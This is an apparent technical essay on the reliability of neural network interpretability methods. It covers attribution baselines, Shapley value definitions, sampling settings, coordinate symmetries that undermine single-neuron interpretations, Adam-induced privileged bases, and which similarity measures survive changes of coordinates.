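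### What implementation invariance guarantees

IG is often recommended because it satisfies implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues define as giving identical attributions for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. Gradients have this property because the chain rule gives the same derivative no matter how a network breaks the computation into steps. LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, lack it because they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of derivatives, and the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences in general.

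This guarantee is useful because two training runs could arrive at different weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd if their attributions to the input differed. But an attribution depends on the input, the baseline and the function, as the notation in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) shows, and implementation invariance only removes the dependence on how the function is implemented. The three-baseline table involves a single function, so the axiom doesn't restrict how attributions vary with the baseline. It doesn't cover the input-shift test either, because the two networks there take differently encoded images and would produce different outputs if given the same numbers. Kindermans and colleagues therefore proposed input invariance as a separate requirement.

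The uniqueness theorems for IG don't settle the choice of baseline either. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, IG is the only one that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. This holds for every baseline, so the theorem determines only the path from the baseline to the input. It also doesn't rule out methods that average over several paths, such as the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along IG's straight path, x₁ is always the smaller value, so IG gives it all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

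### Replacing absent features with draws from the data

Instead of a single baseline, one can average over many possible values of the absent features. Shapley values then need a definition of v(S), the output when only the features in S are present, and there are two common ones. Write x_S for the actual values of the features in S. The interventional version keeps these and draws the other features from the data, ignoring any connection with x_S:

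v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional version draws the others only from cases that match x_S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent of one another.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through a case where the interventional and conditional versions differ. The model, f = x₁, ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), both versions start from the average output, 1/2, when no features are present. Under the interventional version, x₁ is still drawn at random after x₂ is added, so the expected output stays at 1/2 and x₂ gets no credit. Under the conditional version, knowing that x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, so adding x₂ first raises the expected output to 1. x₂ therefore gets 1/2 when it comes first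 and 0 when it comes second, for an average of 1/4, which is half of the total credit even though the model doesn't use x₂.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is right. They argue that the inputs are causes of the program's output, so attribution should measure what happens when someone sets an input, regardless of what caused it in the outside world. They point out that the original justification for the SHAP software used conditional expectations, which the software approximated with interventional ones, and they warn against "improving" the approximation.

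The argument is convincing if the question is which inputs the program uses. It is less convincing if an auditor wants to know how much the program's decisions reveal about a characteristic it never receives directly, because credit for an unused proxy is then the information the auditor wants. The interventional version also runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0, where its behaviour may be untested. The conditional version avoids these combinations but requires estimates of how all the features depend on one another. If a report gives only "SHAP values" without saying which version they are, the reader cannot tell whether a credited feature affects the output at all.

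The reference distribution affects attributions even when features are independent. If f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 1 or 2, and x₁ is 2 in 90% of the data but x₂ in only 20%, their averages are 1.9 and 1.2. Measured from these averages, the attributions for the input (2, 2) are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂. The function treats the two features identically and their values are equal, but x₂ gets more because a value of 2 is rarer for it. Janzing and colleagues think this is right when the aim is to explain a departure from the average.

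### How much the baseline matters in current methods

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three baselines for explaining the predictions of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on 500 ImageNet photographs: an all-zero image, an image filled with the average value of each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the photograph. Besides ordinary integrated gradients (IG), they tested two methods that replace its straight path from baseline to image. Guided IG moves first along features with small gradients, and their own Spectral IG brings in the coarse structure of the image before the fine detail.

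The score they used, DiffID, tracks the model's confidence as pixels are added or removed in order of attribution. It is higher when the top-ranked pixels affect the prediction more.

| Method | Zero | Mean | Blurred | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 0.1471 |
| Guided IG | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 0.0780 |
| Spectral IG | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 0.0316 |

Changing the baseline from zero to a blurred copy nearly doubled the score of ordinary IG. Kim and colleagues emphasise that Spectral IG has the smallest range of scores across baselines, which is an advantage. The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between methods. Spectral IG leads ordinary IG by 0.19 with the zero baseline but by only 0.01 with the blurred one, and Guided IG scores higher than Spectral IG with the mean baseline. The paper's main experiments, like much of the literature, used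 the zero baseline for IG, so part of the apparent benefit of a better path may come from pairing the straight path with a poor baseline. Two heatmaps can also highlight different pixels and still score the same, so a narrow range of scores doesn't establish that the individual explanations agree.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested their method, ERIG, with twelve baselines on two classifiers, the transformer EVA-02 and the convolutional network ResNet101. ERIG divides each step's change in output among the pixels using weights based on squared gradients. The five constant-image baselines (zeros, ones, a random colour, the channel means and the channel medians) gave similar results. Scores based on adding and removing pixels stayed within 0.7% of the group's average on EVA-02 and within 4% on ResNet101, and the overlap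 between highlighted pixels and the pictured object stayed within 8.4% on both.

The other baselines had no consistent effect across the two models, so a baseline that works well on one model may not work well on another. With a baseline of uniform noise, EVA-02's score for adding pixels rose by 4.5%, while the overlap with the object fell by 31%. On ResNet101, the same baseline lowered the score for adding pixels by 7% and gave the best overlap of all twelve. Gaussian noise cut EVA-02's overlap from 0.132 to 0.032 but hardly changed ResNet101's. The random colour did little harm by most measures, but it made ResNet101's heatmaps about a hundred times more sensitive to small changes in the photograph.

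The good agreement among constant-image baselines may not hold for ordinary IG. ERIG's formula has no factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel can receive credit under a black baseline, which may partly explain the agreement. In the table from Kim and colleagues, the zero and mean baselines are both constant images, but IG's score was 74% higher with the mean baseline.

### Averaging over baselines, and searching for the right one

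If no single baseline is right, one response is to use many. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes expected gradients as averaging IG over baselines drawn from a reference distribution, usually the data. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the corresponding form of completeness, in which the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. Averaging attributions over many baselines differs from using the average image as a single baseline. In the x₁·x₂ example, averaging the attributions from baselines (0, 1) and (2, 0) gives (1, 1), while IG from the average baseline, (1, 0.5), gives (0.75, 0.75).

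Averaging over baselines makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice of baseline. It also lets black pixels receive credit, since most baselines in the sample will not be black in the same places. But the analyst now has to choose the distribution of baselines. If 80% of the baselines are (0, 1) and the other two in the table make up 10% each, the credits become 1.7 and 0.3. The choice is easiest to defend when the distribution has a meaning in the field being studied. Martino and Tschiatschek cite work in particle physics that averages over background events, the ordinary collisions that physicists want to distinguish from a signal.

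Martino and Tschiatschek's method, FRInGe, defines the reference by the model's output. It starts at the input and changes it step by step until the model's prediction approaches equal probability for every class, then attributes the difference along that path. This avoids having to decide what an empty image looks like, but someone must still choose the reference prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek mention aiming for a tie between two selected classes as an alternative, to explain why the model preferred one to the other.

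Morasso and colleagues also define neutrality by the model's output, but look for an actual baseline. Their guidelines for two-class problems set three conditions. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. It should lie within the range of the training data, because the boundary is poorly trained elsewhere. And it should be the closest such point to the input, so that the path doesn't cross the boundary again and mix in gradients from another part of it. Their search procedure starts from a data point and repeatedly moves towards a random example of whichever class is currently less probable, taking smaller steps as the probability nears 0.5.

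Morasso and colleagues tested the guidelines only with integrated gradients and on synthetic data: three sets with two or three features, and simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels were informative. The recommended baselines produced only positive attributions, while poorly placed ones produced a mixture of signs. Morasso and colleagues derive the positive signs from the geometry of the closest boundary point, so the signs aren't independent evidence of accuracy. The guidelines are useful for asking what separates a case from the nearest one on which the model would be undecided. A rejected loan applicant might ask that, but a doctor who wants to know how a patient differs from a typical healthy person needs another baseline.

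### When the baseline really is part of the question

The main reply to the complaint about baselines is that each attribution measures a contrast with its baseline. In the credit model, for example, income's contribution depended on which applicant served as the comparison. On this view, all three rows for x₁·x₂ are correct, and the only mistake would be to publish one without its baseline.

I think this is right when the baseline is a case that someone wants to compare with and the report names it. Examples include the average applicant, the background events in particle physics, and the nearest undecided case. An analyst can defend such a choice before seeing any attributions, and the choice doesn't depend on the encoding, because the average applicant is the same whether income is recorded in dollars or thousands of dollars.

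The reply is much weaker for the usual image baselines. Few people are interested in how a photograph compares with a black rectangle. Analysts use black, grey, blurred and noisy images as stand-ins for an image without information, so if the results differ between them, they are conflicting answers to the same question. Morasso and colleagues report that Pascal Sturmfels and colleagues had earlier compared zero, noise, blurred and maximally distant baselines and found none to be the best choice. A claim that certain pixels matter "compared with no information" therefore needs to hold across the reasonable stand-ins. If it holds only for black, the analyst can still make the narrower claim that those pixels matter compared with a black image.

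Specifying the input x and baseline x′ fixes the total to be attributed, f(x) − f(x′), but not how to divide it among the features. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, IG and the Shapley value divided the total differently with the same baseline and input.

### Seeds, samples and other settings

Many attribution methods estimate attributions from random samples, which adds variation even with a fixed baseline. LIME, for example, divides an image into patches called superpixels, greys out random sets of them, and credits each patch according to how the model scores the images in which that patch remains visible. The random seed determines which sets LIME greys out.

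*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) was the first systematic study of how such settings affect heatmaps. It examined seven methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were two ordinary networks and two versions trained to ignore small adversarial changes to the pixels. Rerunning LIME with a new seed and its default settings changed the explanation of a single prediction. Accuracy scores averaged over the whole dataset, which papers usually publish, didn't reveal this sensitivity, because an average can stay stable while individual heatmaps change.

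Using more samples reduces this kind of variation. The error of an average over N independent samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so using four times as many masks roughly halves the differences between seeds. The number of samples needed depends on the model. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of copies from 50 to 800, the heatmap for an ordinary ResNet changed over five times as much as the one for its adversarially trained version.

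But the samples converge on whatever quantity the other settings define. In LIME, the number of superpixels determines which regions can receive credit, and sampling more masks cannot separate the cat from the sofa if one superpixel covers both. The figures in *CVPR 2020 SAM Poster* (2020) suggest that such settings can matter far more than the seed. Varying the number of superpixels in LIME produced a standard deviation in accuracy scores about 130 times as large as varying the seed did.

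A SmoothGrad heatmap can mislead even when it has converged well. As the number of noisy copies grew, the ordinary ResNet's heatmap became more similar to the plain gradient of the adversarially trained ResNet, by a factor of up to about 1.4 on a standard measure of image similarity. Neither classifier had changed. Averaging had removed fine variation from the first heatmap, and the second was already smooth. Someone who compared only these heatmaps might conclude that the models work more alike than they do.

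IG has a similar numerical setting, the number of steps used to approximate the integral, and completeness provides a check on it. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), taking the gradient at the end of each of 10 equal steps gives credits of 1.1 each. They add up to 2.2 instead of 2, which shows that more steps are needed, and 100 steps give 2.02. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 gradient evaluations sufficient in practice, although Martino and Tschiatschek warn that the error can be substantial where gradients change sharply. The check detects only numerical error, since every row of the three-baseline table satisfies completeness exactly.

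Methods that search for an explanation can also give different results depending on where the search starts and when it stops. Meaningful Perturbation starts from a random mask and improves it step by step, looking for the smallest blurred region that brings the class score close to zero. Bansal and colleagues note that such searches are generally not convex, so they can end at different solutions, and that analysts often stop them after an arbitrary number of steps. If a photograph contains two regions and blurring either one is enough to remove the evidence for the class, one random seed may lead to the first region and another to the second. Both masks are valid solutions, so neither a longer search nor averaging the masks will determine which one is correct.

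## Hidden coordinates and the interpretation of single neurons

Unlike an input pixel, which is the same for every network that receives the image, a hidden neuron has no identity outside its own network. An analyst has to infer what it represents from the inputs that activate it. Reparameterizing the network can change which inputs those are without changing the function it computes, so the interpretation may describe the coordinates more than the computation. This problem is more serious in some layers than in others, because each part of the architecture permits different reparameterizations.

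### Changes that leave the output the same

Reordering, as with units 12 and 57 earlier, works wherever a network applies the same function to each neuron separately.

Neurons also have no fixed scale if they use the ReLU function, which returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. For any positive c,

ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z)

so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. Take a neuron with an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, which adds 6 to the next layer. With c = 10, its activation is 20 and its outgoing weight is 0.3, and it still adds 6. A ranking of neurons by activation can therefore be arbitrary, while a ranking by contribution to the next layer is not.

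Many language models use SwiGLU layers, where each neuron's value is the product of a nonlinear gate and a second term that is linear in the input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying the linear term by a constant c and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by c leaves the layer's output unchanged. Since c can be negative, whether a neuron's value rises or falls on French text is arbitrary.

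The residual stream of a transformer allows rotations. Before each layer reads the stream, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation R doesn't change a vector's length, so the divisor stays the same and

RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x)·R

When the stream is rotated by R, every matrix W that writes to it becomes WR, and every matrix W that reads from it becomes RᵀW. Since R·Rᵀ is the identity, each layer receives exactly what it did before. *ARO* (2026) emphasises that this symmetry couples all the layers, because the same rotation must be applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

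Two details of normalization complicate this. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and a general rotation would mix coordinates with different gains. If the gains stay in place, the exact symmetries are reorderings and sign flips, which *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) uses to carry findings between coordinate systems. If the gains are first multiplied into the next weight matrix, any rotation works. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation must keep that direction fixed. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that this subtraction can instead be moved into the neighbouring weights, which leaves an RMSNorm and again allows any rotation.

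Attention heads allow the most freedom in the choice of coordinates. A head computes attention scores by comparing one token's query vector with other tokens' key vectors, then copies value vectors from those tokens through an output matrix. The scores depend on the query and key weights only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ, so for any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q·M and W_K with W_K·(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves them unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives this rule and the matching one for values and outputs, in which replacing W_V with W_V·M and W_O with M⁻¹·W_O preserves their product. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product W_V·W_O, not individual value directions, can be identified from the head's output.

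Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most current models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rules out most of the coordinate changes in the query-key space that would otherwise leave the model's outputs the same, but it doesn't restrict the value-output space. A head's queries can still be multiplied by a constant if its keys are divided by the same constant, and this rescaling is enough to change some measurements. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that the gradients for the query and key weights scale in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while the model's outputs do not.

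| Site | Permitted changes | What they leave fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | Reordering, positive scaling | Each neuron's contribution to the next layer |
| SwiGLU neurons | Reordering, scaling, sign flips | Each neuron's contribution to the next layer |
| Residual stream, gains absorbed | Any rotation | Lengths, and what each layer reads |
| Query-key space, no RoPE | Any invertible matrix | Attention scores |
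| Value-output space | Any invertible matrix | The product W_V·W_O |

### Losing the French neuron

Suppose two coordinates of a residual stream track language, with French text giving (1, 0) and German text giving (0, 1). A later layer detects French with the weights (1, 0), so it gets 1 for French and 0 for German. An analyst who looks at the first coordinate will find it active on French and inactive on German, and may call it the French neuron.

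Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns French into (0.71, 0.71) and German into (−0.71, 0.71). The first coordinate is now positive for French and negative for German, and the second is the same for both. The detector's weights also rotate, to (0.71, 0.71), so its output is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for French and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for German.

After the rotation, the model behaves the same on every input but no longer has a French neuron. It still has a French direction, which rotated with the space from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), so a claim about the direction is equivariant. In a layer that permits rotation, "the model has a direction for French" can be a finding about the computation, but "the model has a neuron for French" also depends on the coordinates used to write the weights.

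### Where neurons are not free to rotate

The same rotation changes the result when applied just before a ReLU. In the original coordinates, ReLU leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) as they are. In the rotated coordinates, it turns German's (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), and the French detector then gives 0.5 for German text instead of 0. The order of the two operations matters because a rotation mixes the coordinates, while an elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each one separately. Later weights can't correct this, because ReLU has discarded the negative number.

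The architecture of such a layer therefore makes its neurons a privileged basis. This favours aligning concepts with single neurons during training, because a neuron can cut off one concept without disturbing another only if the two lie on separate axes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes this as the usual explanation for why any neurons are interpretable. Although this is a reason to examine neurons, the same paper notes that single neurons may be uninterpretable while other directions in the layer are interpretable.

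### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Early evidence conflicted on whether single neurons are special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked a neuron, found the held-out images that activated it most, and looked for what those images had in common. They then did the same for random directions, which combine many neurons. They tried this on handwritten digits and, using the image classifier AlexNet, on photographs. The images for random directions seemed just as closely related as those for single neurons, so they concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole.

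Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a score. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they highlighted the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the regions labelled with a concept such as dog. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. A neuron counted as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, and a layer's result was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

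*Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations* (2017) tested the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classified scenes. Randomly rotating the layer reduced the number of concepts matched by individual neurons by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rest of the network could undo the rotation before using the layer's output, so the rotated version classified scenes exactly as well. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both of the networks it tested.

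The results are compatible because many directions can look coherent in their top images even if few track one concept across the data. Suppose a neuron highlights 1,000 patches, 400 of which show dogs, and the data set contains 1,000 dog patches. Its score is 400/1,600 = 0.25. A random direction might highlight only 60 dog patches among its 1,000, for a score of 60/1,940 = 0.03, which is too low to count. But its ten strongest patches could all show dogs, so it would still pass an inspection of the top images.

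Inspection by eye also allows a loose definition of a concept. Szegedy and colleagues describe one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", and they describe one single neuron in a similar either-or way. Bau and colleagues' count is stricter in another way, because ten directions that all detect dogs add only one concept to the total.

Network Dissection is the better evidence that the neurons in that layer were special, but it covers only the concepts in the labelled data, so it would miss a rotated direction that matched an unlabelled concept. The detectors it found also varied in quality. For the neurons in that layer of AlexNet that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels written by people.

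### Coordinates that stand out in the residual stream

The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity, so concepts should lie in arbitrary directions and spread over many coordinates. In practice, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest; Tim Dettmers had found values up to 20 times larger. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried to explain why these large values lined up with the axes. Their model had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates reached an absolute value above 6 at some point.

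Elhage and colleagues measured alignment without a threshold by using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. If every concept points in a random direction, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. An activation with one coordinate of 20 and 99 coordinates of ±1 has a kurtosis over 60. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the activations at random. Kurtosis can detect a preferred set of axes because it changes under rotation, which would also make it a poor measure of what a model computes.

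Elhage and colleagues then ruled out possible causes. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that has no preferred axes. Rotating all the weights of a trained model hardly changed its loss, which counted against rounding errors that favour some coordinates. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation inserted between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was about 3. The heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates where the layers computed when every layer used the same rotation, but almost vanished when each connection had its own. The outliers therefore followed the axes in which the layers stored their weights.

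This left Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights during training, as the most likely cause. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. Adam's direction changes only because the axes did. Gradient descent would have followed (3, 4) in both cases.

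Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively because they hadn't trained a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran that test on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the value for a normal distribution, which is 3. With gradient descent plus momentum, it stayed at about 3 throughout, even though this run needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but ran it in rotated coordinates, and the kurtosis was close to 3 with no loss of performance. This second result is especially informative because it changes the axes while keeping the adaptive steps.

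However, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci et al., 2024) attributes extreme outliers to Adam's separate step sizes in combination with normalization layers, not to Adam alone. Its outlier measure is a version of kurtosis that equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large. In a 125-million-parameter model, switching from AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, to SOAP, which runs Adam in axes learned from the gradients, lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. But a redesigned transformer block without the usual normalization also kept kurtosis low under AdamW. At 7 billion parameters, it peaked below 10 with the new block and rose above 600 with the standard one.

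Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) show in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam's performance can depend on its axes. Randomly rotating the parameter space made Adam worse at training transformers, although some structured rotations did no harm or even helped. The rotations that Elhage and colleagues inserted affected only the residual stream and appear to have been harmless.

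### What newer work on optimizers adds

The large values themselves can be useful, though their alignment with the standard axes may be a side effect of training, as Elhage and colleagues called it. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that coordinate 1423 in Qwen3-235B is large on most tokens regardless of the text, and that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS have similar coordinates. Because RMSNorm divides by the size of the whole vector, one large coordinate shrinks all the others. For example, RMSNorm leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, but turns the first three coordinates of (1, 1, 1, 10) into about 0.2 each.

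Qiu and colleagues tested this on 2-billion-parameter models. Capping the activations at 100 made training diverge, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss slightly. When they added a learned gate after each RMSNorm in a model with gated attention, giving it another way to rescale, its largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and its loss improved a little. Coordinate 1423 may therefore not stand for a concept, since it seems mainly to control the scale of the other coordinates. This is compatible with the evidence about Adam, because a large component in any direction would increase the vector's length. The need to rescale explains why a large component exists but not why it lies along an axis.

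*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam's axes affect more than the appearance of the activations. The paper sorts optimizers by whether rotating the starting weights rotates the result in the same way. It does for gradient descent, Shampoo, Muon and a version of Adam with one step size shared by all weights, but not for standard Adam, RMSProp, Lion or Adafactor. Muon has this property because it treats each weight matrix as a whole, giving the update equal strength in all the main directions of the accumulated gradient.

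Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair computed the same function at the start, but Singh had rotated the query and key weights of each head in one of them. Both then saw the same data in the same order. Control pairs differed only by a tiny random perturbation. Under Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as those of the control pairs. By the end of training, the query-key weight products of the two models in a rotated pair differed by 56% of their size. Under gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close together as the control pairs.

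No rotation inside a head can change that product, so the two networks had learned different attention patterns rather than the same patterns in different coordinates. Rotating a network before training it with Adam can change what it learns, while rotating it after training changes only how it is described.

The choice of optimizer matters more now that some large models are trained with optimizers other than Adam. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 trained them with Muon, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2's developers used a variant of Muon. Such models may still have preferred axes, because developers usually keep Adam for the embeddings, which write the first vector into the residual stream. Switching to Muon for fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove outliers either. In *Advancing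 Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. An analyst interpreting single coordinates of a residual stream should measure their alignment in that model instead of inferring it from the architecture.

### Choosing units by what they do

If the given coordinates are unreliable, an analyst can look for units defined by their effects. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses the Jacobian, the table of how much each coordinate in one layer changes each coordinate in the next. Its new axes are the directions through which one layer most strongly affects the next, and it drops directions that have no effect on the output. These axes rotate with the activations, so the method would find the same French direction in both versions of the example above.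 Learned dictionaries, which a later section covers, look instead for directions that are rarely active.

It isolated the relevant directions in small networks for modular addition and image classification. The new units don't depend on the choice of coordinates, but in two language models, GPT2-small and a 1-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they were no more interpretable than those from principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which activations vary most.

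Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ_c U_c·V_cᵀ

where piece c reads the activation along one direction, V_c, and writes its result along another, U_c. These directions need not match any neuron. There are endless ways to write such a sum, so the method searches for one in which each input needs only a few pieces and the rest can be removed without changing the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the search cheaper and less sensitive to its settings than an earlier version, and recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately.

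*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token. Training then weakens the supposedly unnecessary pieces in many combinations, some random and some chosen to do as much damage as possible, and penalises any change in the output. Combinations matter because two pieces may cancel each other. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged even though removing only one would change it, so the method should count both as necessary.

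The result had about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model used an average of 205 per token. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. Heads are distinct units of the architecture because each computes its own attention pattern, so this is another case where architectural units are not necessarily functional units. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

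The decomposition is still far from exact. Keeping only the pieces that the method marked as necessary raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. The guarantee against damaging combinations was also limited. After a 20-step search for the worst combination, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance wouldn't necessarily be desirable, so someone still has to choose how much to require.

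The search also balances five goals, including accuracy, using few pieces and keeping each piece simple, and the analyst decides how much each goal counts. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that their formulas for these goals are the best ones. Parameter decomposition removes the dependence on neurons and axes but introduces new settings, and changing the balance between the goals could split the same network weights into different pieces.

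## Angles, dimensions and similarity scores under a change of coordinates

Analysts who distrust single neurons usually turn to directions. They measure the angle between two directions, count how many dimensions a set of activations fills, or score how similar two networks' activations are. These measures don't refer to any particular neuron, but only some of them are unaffected by a change of coordinates in general. Many stay the same only under rotations, and at least one established way of counting dimensions can give a different result even after a rotation.

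### The four parts of a claim

The linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent concepts as directions. Yao and colleagues argue that it is a family of claims, and that an analyst must specify four things to pick out one of them: the symmetry group, the kind of object that represents the concept (such as a vector, a line or a subspace), the procedure that computes this object from activations, and the property that the analyst claims the object has. The procedure must be equivariant under the symmetry group, and the property must be invariant under it.

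Suppose an analyst subtracts the average activation on German text from the average on French text to get a difference v. If new coordinates turn every activation h into Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a constant shift, the shift cancels in the subtraction and v becomes Av. The procedure is therefore equivariant under every invertible affine change of coordinates.

Principal component analysis also returns a direction, the one in which activations vary most, but the result depends on how length is measured. If the activations' x and y coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, it returns the x-axis. Stretching the y-axis tenfold makes it return the y-axis. Directions found by different procedures can therefore support claims of different strength.

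The symmetry group must contain at least every function-preserving reparameterization that the architecture permits at the site being studied. A claim that also holds under a larger group is stronger, and Yao and colleagues measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it holds.

The audit of common quantities uses three groups of transformations. The largest is the group of affine maps. Similarities rotate, reflect and shift the space and scale all lengths by one factor. Isometries do the same without the scaling. The table's main rows include CCA and CKA, two scores for comparing networks.

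| Survives | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Any affine map | Exact rank, span, whether two subspaces intersect, CCA |
| Similarities only | Angle and cosine between directions, leading principal subspace, nearest-neighbour agreement, linear CKA |
| Isometries only | Norm, distance, size of a steering intervention, reconstruction error of an SAE |

### Steering vectors and probes

A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to an activation to change the model's behaviour. It transforms like the difference between French and German text, from v to Av. A probe works differently, because it reads a number off an activation by computing w·h. For it to give the same reading after h becomes Ah, its weights must change from w to A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w. The two changes then cancel:

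(A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v

A change of coordinates can alter the angle between a steering vector v and a probe w, but not how much adding v changes the probe's reading. Suppose v and w are both (1, 1). Their cosine is 1, and adding v to an activation raises the reading by 2. If new coordinates double the first number in each activation and halve the second, v becomes (2, 0.5) and w becomes (0.5, 2). Adding v still raises the reading by 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, but the cosine falls to 0.47.

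Software stores steering vectors and probes as lists of d numbers, so it is easy to compare them by cosine or to add a probe's weights to an activation as if they were a steering vector. Whether this makes sense depends on the group of allowed coordinate changes. The inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself, so in a residual stream that permits only rotations, the vector and the probe turn together and the cosine between them is meaningful. If the change of coordinates also scales activations up by a factor of ten, the steering vector becomes ten times longer and the probe ten times shorter. The cosine between them stays the same, but adding the probe's weights to the activations now shifts them a hundred times less, relative to their size.

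The remedy is to set the vector's length separately from its direction. Yao and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Li and others that scales a probe's direction to length 1 and then multiplies it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. The resulting push scales with the activations, so it remains equivalent under a similarity transformation (any combination of rotation, reflection, shift and uniform rescaling).

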